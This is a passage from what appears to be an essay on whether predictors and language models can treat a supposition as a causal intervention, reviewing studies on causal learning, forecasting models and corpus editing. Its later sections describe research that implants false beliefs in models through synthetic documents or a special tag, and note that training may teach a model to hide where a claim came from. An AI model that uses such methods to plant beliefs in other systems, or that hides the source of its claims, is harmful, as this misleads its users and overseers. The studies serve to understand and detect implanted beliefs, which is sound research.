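The less often the manager chooses the apparently worse developer, the larger these payments become and the more the manager can lose. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) tries to avoid this cost by having experts forecast an observable proxy for each option's consequences, so that their scores don't depend on the decision.

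### A described coin is also evidence

A user can describe a random choice in a prompt just by writing that somebody flipped a coin. But a model may never have trained on a case like the one in the prompt, whereas traders lose money if they misjudge what follows a real coin flip. The model also conditions on the description of the coin flip.

Gui and Toubia's random prices lead the model to predict survey answers. That suited their test, since the human answers also came from a survey, but a shop owner wants to know what people do with their own money. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that mentioning the experiment can change the psychology that the model simulates, so the demand curve could look right even though the model simulated the wrong psychology. The user could instead describe a shop that randomises its prices, but the model might then infer a large online retailer, because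 a corner shop is unlikely to run pricing experiments.

When the change is to world history, there may be no believable random event, such as a coin flip, for the prompt to give as its cause. Governments do use lotteries, for instance to allocate visas, and a model can learn from text about them. But a government that drew lots over whether to halt AI development would be very unusual, and a model would predict that it treats safety researchers in unusual ways too. The model might also continue the prompt as if it came from a novel.

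A user could drop the story and write do(halt), or ask for the effects of a halt "as if imposed". In a predictor's training data, such phrases mostly come from people who write about causal inference. The most likely continuation is therefore an analyst's estimate, and a good analyst would not revise the years before the halt. But the predictor would be predicting what the analyst believes about AI research, which could be less accurate than what the predictor has learned about the field.

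## Can a predictor be trained to treat a condition as an intervention?

The wording of a prompt can elicit only what the predictor learned in training. Developers can also change the training, as Gui and Toubia did when they fine-tuned a model on people's answers to randomly drawn prices. But most training data doesn't come from experiments, and some questions about interventions can't be answered from observational data, however much there is.

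### Two lamps across the street

Imagine watching two lamps, A and B, in a window across the street. Both are on 40% of the time, both are off 40% of the time, and each is on alone 10% of the time. Perhaps somebody switches A on and off at random, and a faulty sensor makes B copy it four times out of five. Or perhaps somebody switches B, and A does the copying. The record is the same in both cases:

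P(B on | A on) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

If a visitor goes in and switches A on by hand, the two cases differ:

P(B on | do(A on)) = 0.8 if B copies A

P(B on | do(A on)) = 0.5 if A copies B

A predictor trained on the record will answer 0.8 either way, and a longer record won't change that.

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove that for almost every causal system, observational data are not enough to answer some questions about interventions. According to *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021), this also holds for neural networks, no matter how large and flexible.

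*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) puts a lower limit on the resulting error. Suppose two causal systems fit the data equally well but give different results for a share d of the possible interventions. A learner that has only the data must make the same predictions whichever system is real, so its error rates in the two cases add up to at least d, and one of them is at least d/2.

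They also show the problem in image classifiers. They trained networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no mistakes on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited single digits, which can break the link between hue and shape, the networks disagreed with the shape-based labels for 26% of the edits. Labels based on hue alone disagree with the shape-based labels equally often, which suggests that the networks had learned to rely on hue. More tests on unedited images would not have revealed this.

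### Experiments in the training text

Pearl argued in 2018 that a system which only optimises some property of observed data can never go beyond the first level, association. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that passive data is "not necessarily strictly observational". A language model that reads a scientific paper is still reading a report of what happened when somebody changed something. A note that an electrician switched lamp A on a hundred times, and that B was on about fifty of those times, would show which lamp copies the other.

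One experiment tested whether a network can learn to experiment just by imitating an expert. Each game had five variables with a new set of causal links. The expert first changed each variable in turn to observe the effects, then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. The network trained only on records of these games, in which variable D never influenced variable E, even indirectly. In the test games, changing D was the main way to make E large. The network still scored close to the best possible result, and its choices matched the expert's strategy better than rules based on correlations did. In a version with ten variables, it also learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even when it had never seen that combination of variables before.

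Imitation failed in the game with the prize and the frog because the expert knew something that the records left out. Here the expert learns the causal links from experiments that are in the records, so the imitator can learn the same links by repeating those experiments.

The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. It played a game in which one feature of an object (colour, shape or texture) determined the reward. The prompt contained four example games in which the feature that mattered was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could then work out by experiment when the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had picked examples that worked well for the first two features, so this was a favourable test.

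Explanations can even resolve an ambiguity in the data. In another experiment, the winning object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the results didn't show which feature mattered. Networks that also had to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape when the unique colour, shape and texture no longer belonged to the same object.

These results weaken Pearl's conclusion, but they are about learners that can experiment. A user who asks what would happen if we halted AI development wants an answer without running the experiment. The predictor has to apply what it has learned about causes to a change that exists only in the prompt.

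### Markers for "observed" and "set"

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) came closer to this situation in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*. They trained a small transformer on an artificial language in which one marker means that somebody observed a value and another means that somebody set it. The language describes 59,049 causal systems, each with four variables and a code name. In one of the simplest, V1 is random noise around zero, and V2 is V1 plus an equal amount of independent noise. If someone observes that V2 is 2, the best estimate of V1 is 1, because each source of noise probably contributed half. If someone sets V2 to 2, the best estimate of V1 remains 0.

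The training text contained two kinds of string. Some gave noisy measurements from a system, often after an intervention. Others gave a question about observed and set values, followed by the correct answer. The researchers left out all question-and-answer strings for 1,000 of the systems. The network answered questions about these systems with an average error of 0.016, about the same as for the other systems. Always guessing the overall average would have given an error of about 2.2.

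So ordinary next-token training can teach a network to treat the two markers differently and to apply the difference to systems whose worked answers were not in its training data. This doesn't conflict with the limits on observational data, because the training data included experimental measurements from every system. It also included correct answers for 58,049 very similar systems.

The researchers could also read many of the causal links from the network's internal activity. In one example, they altered the activity to add a link that the system didn't have, and the network then answered as if the system had it. This is a small-scale version of the interpretability tool that Hubinger and colleagues hoped for.

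With natural text, there is less reason to expect the right distinctions to emerge without help. In *CausalNTP*, Arpit (2026) finds that transformers trained on ordinary next-token prediction do not learn to rely only on the causally relevant parts of the preceding text, regardless of the order in which causes and effects appear. A modified training method achieves this in a simulated world, and Arpit reports similar gains in a first test on natural-language question answering.

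### Training on simulated interventions

In another approach, the correct answers come from a simulator. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, use a prior-data fitted network, a transformer that takes a whole table of data as input and has trained on simulated tables. For each training example, their program invents a causal system and generates a table of observations from it. It then intervenes on one variable in the same system and records the outcome y. The network has to predict that outcome from the observations alone, with the usual penalty:

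−log q(y | do(t), x, table)

Here t is the value the intervention sets, x stands for the other facts about the case, and q is the probability the network gives to the outcome. After training on millions of invented systems, the network can estimate an intervention's effect from a new table without a causal graph.

This does not get around the problem of the lamps. Suppose that, among the simulated systems that produce the lamps' record, B copies A in half and A copies B in the other half. The average penalty is then lowest if the network answers

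0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65

If B copied A in 90% of those systems, the best answer would be 0.77. Both figures are averages over the possibilities, weighted by how often the simulator produces them, so neither is right for any actual pair of lamps. The researchers therefore warn that the method depends on how well their simulated systems represent real ones.

In simulations covering six kinds of causal structure, Do-PFN did about as well as methods that were given the true causal graph. It clearly beat Dont-PFN, a comparison network that trained on the same simulated systems but predicted observational outcomes, which is good evidence that the training target makes the difference. When a hidden confounder made the exact effect impossible to determine, Do-PFN predicted a wide range of outcomes, and the width was about right. It also did well on two real datasets, but the researchers calculated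 the "true" outcomes there from generally accepted causal graphs, not from experiments. Do-PFN works only on tables, not text, and handles only interventions with two possible values.

### Four forecasting models and a confounded history

Few developers train a model on interventions from the start. Most people take a predictor already trained to forecast and ask it what would happen if they changed something. Businesses do this with time-series models, which forecast quantities such as sales. Newer ones accept a plan for a variable the user controls, such as advertising, so the user can compare the forecasts for two plans. Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, tested whether the difference between the forecasts is the effect of changing the plan or only an association. The models were Chronos-2, TiRex-2, TabPFN-TS and TimesFM-2.5, which needed an add-on to use the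 controlled variable.

Bai simulated systems in which a confounder Z affects both the controlled variable X and the outcome Y:

X now = 0.5 × (previous X) + α × (previous Z) + noise

Y now = 0.5 × (previous Y) + X now + γ × (previous Z) + noise

For a shop, X could be advertising, Y sales and Z customers' willingness to spend. Raising X by one unit immediately raises Y by one unit, so the true effect is 1. α is above zero in an observational history, because the shop advertises more when customers are keen to buy, and zero in a randomised history. Each model received a history and two plans for X, one higher than the other by a fixed amount. Its estimate of the effect was the difference between the first values of Y it forecast under the two plans, divided by the difference in X.

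The confounding gap is the average estimate after observational histories minus the average estimate after randomised ones. A model that identified the effect would have a gap of 0, but so would a model that ignored X, as TimesFM-2.5 did without its add-on. When Chronos-2 was given the confounder's past values, its estimates of the effect, averaged over nine strengths of confounding, were 1.72 after observational histories and 0.75 after randomised ones, a gap of 0.97.

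For comparison, Bai calculated the gap of a least-squares regression fitted to the same histories. The slope in the table shows how a model's gap grows relative to the regression's as the confounding gets stronger.

| Method | Slope with the confounder hidden | Share of the gap left once the confounder's future values are supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.00 | 0% |
| TabPFN-TS | 1.00 | 89% |
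| TimesFM-2.5 with add-on | 1.26 | 88% |
| TiRex-2 | 1.34 | 107% |
| Chronos-2 | 1.64 | 58% |

Giving the models the confounder's past values didn't help, and Chronos-2's slope rose to 1.78. Three of the models are more confounded than the regression because their forecasts immediately apply the long-run association between X and Y, like a regression that leaves out the previous value of Y. When Bai removed the effect of X completely, all four models still predicted an effect of between 0.44 and 0.72 from observational histories, but correctly predicted almost none from randomised histories.

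When the confounder is hidden, the data may not determine the effect, so not all of this is a failure of the models. Bai therefore built pairs of systems that produce the same joint distribution of X and Y but have different effects, like the two lamps. Without enough information about the confounder, no method could tell the two systems in a pair apart, so giving the same answer for both was correct. Supplying the confounder's future values made the effect identifiable. Least squares then recovered 100% of the true difference, Chronos-2 75% and TiRex-2 34%.

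The missing part was not due to a lack of information inside the models. Simple classifiers trained on their internal activity correctly identified whether a history was observational or randomised 96% of the time for Chronos-2 and 94% for TiRex-2. Similar readouts could estimate the true effect fairly well, although the forecasts reflected little of this information. However, classifying from the raw statistics of the history is even more accurate, so the activity may simply preserve those statistics. We therefore can't conclude that the models had computed the effect but left it out of their forecasts.

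### What retraining repaired

Bai first tried to correct Chronos-2 without retraining it. Adding a "do" flag to the input had almost no effect, as expected, since the model had never seen the flag before. Adding example series from randomised systems improved the estimates after randomised histories but did not change those after confounded histories.

Retraining worked better. Bai trained the model for a few minutes on 3,000 synthetic series in which X was randomised, using the ordinary forecasting objective. This cut the gap by about 80% but raised the error on ordinary forecasts by 47%. Mixing in series like those from the model's original training limited that increase to about 10% and still cut the gap by up to 83%. The final method also used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. It cut the gap by 52% to 61% and raised forecast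 error by 1% to 3%, which met a target Bai had set in advance.

The separate estimates make the final recipe look less impressive than the gap does:

| Chronos-2, with the confounder's past visible | Estimate after observational histories | Estimate after randomised histories | Effect reported when there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1.72 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Final recipe | 1.46 | 1.01 | 0.41 |
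| Least squares | 1.42 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Half of the reduction in the gap comes from correcting an underestimate after randomised histories. After observational histories, the model's estimate is now about as confounded as a regression's. Retraining all the parameters brought that estimate down to between 1.07 and 1.22, but reduced forecast accuracy more. Retraining also made Chronos-2 worse on the matched pairs, where the share of the true difference it recovered fell from 75% to 61% with the final recipe, and to 48% with one of the versions that retrained all the parameters.

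The improvement carried over to stronger confounding than the training series contained, and to a system with curved instead of straight-line relationships. It carried over less well to real equipment. In a laboratory wind tunnel, the final recipe's estimate of an intake fan's effect on air pressure was about half the true effect. For a set of coloured lights, its estimates were 1.15 to 1.52 times the true effect.

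Bai also trained the model with a "do" flag and correct counterfactual outcomes. The gap shrank, but mainly because the estimate after randomised histories overshot to 1.13, while the estimate after observational histories fell only to 1.57. The markers used by Butkus and Kriegeskorte were successful, but their network saw the same systems repeatedly under fixed names. Bai's model had to work out each new system from a single history, and it had far fewer examples. Either difference could explain the weaker result.

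When a shop sets its advertising in the usual way and only wants a forecast, a model trained on randomised series could make the opposite mistake, as in Gui and Toubia's Pepsi example, and treat the advertising as an intervention. Bai measured the 1% to 3% loss in forecasting performance on series without any controlled variable, so it doesn't show whether the retrained model still conditions when it should.

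### Editing the corpus to fit the supposition

Hubinger and colleagues mention a more drastic option of removing whatever makes the condition implausible from the pre-training data. To condition on a nuclear war in 2020, for example, developers would delete the newspapers from 2021 and 2022 that show a world at peace. The corpus would then be consistent with the prompt, so the model should assign a lower probability to the prompt being fiction or a forgery.

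Deleting the cases that don't fit a condition is the same as conditioning on it. If developers remove every document about a low-priced store, 80% of the remaining stores are upmarket, and the predictor gives a shopper a 0.50 probability of buying. To get the interventional answer of 0.35, they would also have to give each remaining document about a discount store four times the weight of one about an upmarket store. That requires a label for the kind of store. It also requires some documents in which the condition holds, so it wouldn't work for newspapers from after a nuclear war in 2020, because no real ones exist.

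Hubinger and colleagues also worry that the model might start predicting the filter. A corpus without any newspapers from a peaceful 2021 could come from a world at war, or from an ordinary world in which somebody deleted those newspapers. The training data would be identical in both cases. A model that learned the second explanation would write whatever could have passed the filter, and that text need not describe what would have happened after a war.

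Nobody seems to have tested this worry directly, but research on adding documents to training data is relevant. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers train a model on thousands of documents, such as articles and textbook pages, in which another model has treated a false claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used this method to implant claims such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The trained model used the claim in related tasks, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, and usually defended it when another model argued against it. Claims that appeared only in a prompt also affected related answers, but the model often gave them up when challenged. Fine-tuning was less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity.

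The edits also left traces in a smaller model's internal activity, which the researchers used to train classifiers to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. The classifiers caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's training data ended. The classifier they examined relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, and the synthetic documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages. A model could in principle use such clues to recognise edited material. Slocum and colleagues point out that a detectable difference doesn't mean the model disbelieves the claim. It also doesn't show that the model is predicting the editing process.

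Fine-tuning a new model for every supposition takes a lot of compute. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, instead trained one model to accept any claim inside a special tag. They placed a tag before each training document, containing the false claim that the document assumed. They tested the model on new claims and counted an answer as a success only if the model acted on the claim without citing the tag as its source. For an eight-billion-parameter model, the success rate on simple questions rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

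The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims. The results were weaker for absurd claims, for events after the model's training data ended, and when the user pushed back. An extra round of training penalised any mention of the tag, which may have taught the model not to mention the tag without changing how it treated the claim. The model's internal activity provides some evidence that the main training did more than that. When Sutradhar and Roger translated this activity into words, terms like "false" and "wrong" came up no more often for a false claim in the tag than for a true one.

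The tag comes close to the "omniscient narrator" that Lucassen and colleagues imagined, because it makes the model less likely to treat a supposition as a story or a test. But it marks a claim as true, not as imposed by an intervention. The tests in both studies mostly cover related facts and later consequences, where treating the claim as true and treating it as imposed often lead to the same answers. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to ask about causes. One of the implanted claims is that Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in January 2025. A model that conditions on this claim should change its answers about Indonesian politics in 2024, while a model that treats the withdrawal as imposed should not. Researchers could train a second tag to mark claims as imposed, using documents in which everything before the change stays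 as it was.

### From simulated systems to world history

Whoever writes those documents would still have to know what the change causes. A simulator can calculate this for an invented system, and Gui and Toubia could ask real shoppers, but nobody can halt AI development at random a few thousand times and record the results. If a language model writes the outcomes instead, the predictor learns that model's predictions about research and politics.

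Developers could train on cases with known answers, such as simulations and randomised trials, and hope that the model also treats larger changes as imposed. But in the wind tunnel, a laboratory system with a handful of variables, the retrained forecaster got the size of the effect wrong. The causal graph is a further problem. Khanzadeh and colleagues can certify how their image classifiers respond to edits by choosing edits on which the remaining explanations disagree. This took an average of 13.6 edits per image, but the guarantee holds only if the true explanation is among the candidates. When a network bypassed a component that all the candidates relied on, the certificates could be worthless without warning, and twenty random checks exposed only 69% of the worthless ones. For a change to world history, nobody has a complete list of candidate explanations or can run the checks.

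However, part of the training doesn't need real outcomes, because imposing a halt in 2027 can't change what governments thought in 2026. Developers could ask a model about 2026 with and without the imposed halt and train it until the answers match. This doesn't require a full causal graph, since dates show which facts come before the change. But the model might learn to give matching answers about 2026 while still forecasting as if the world were more cautious.

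A stricter check compares the model's forecast with its own adjusted answer. In the earlier example with invented numbers, governments take the risks of AI seriously with probability 0.2, and excellent research follows a halt with probability 0.3 if they do and 0.1 if they don't. For an imposed halt, the model should therefore give excellent research a probability of

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14

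If the model gives 0.24, it is still treating the halt as evidence that governments were cautious. This test only checks for confounders that somebody has thought of, and a model could pass it while being wrong about both the 0.3 and the 0.1.
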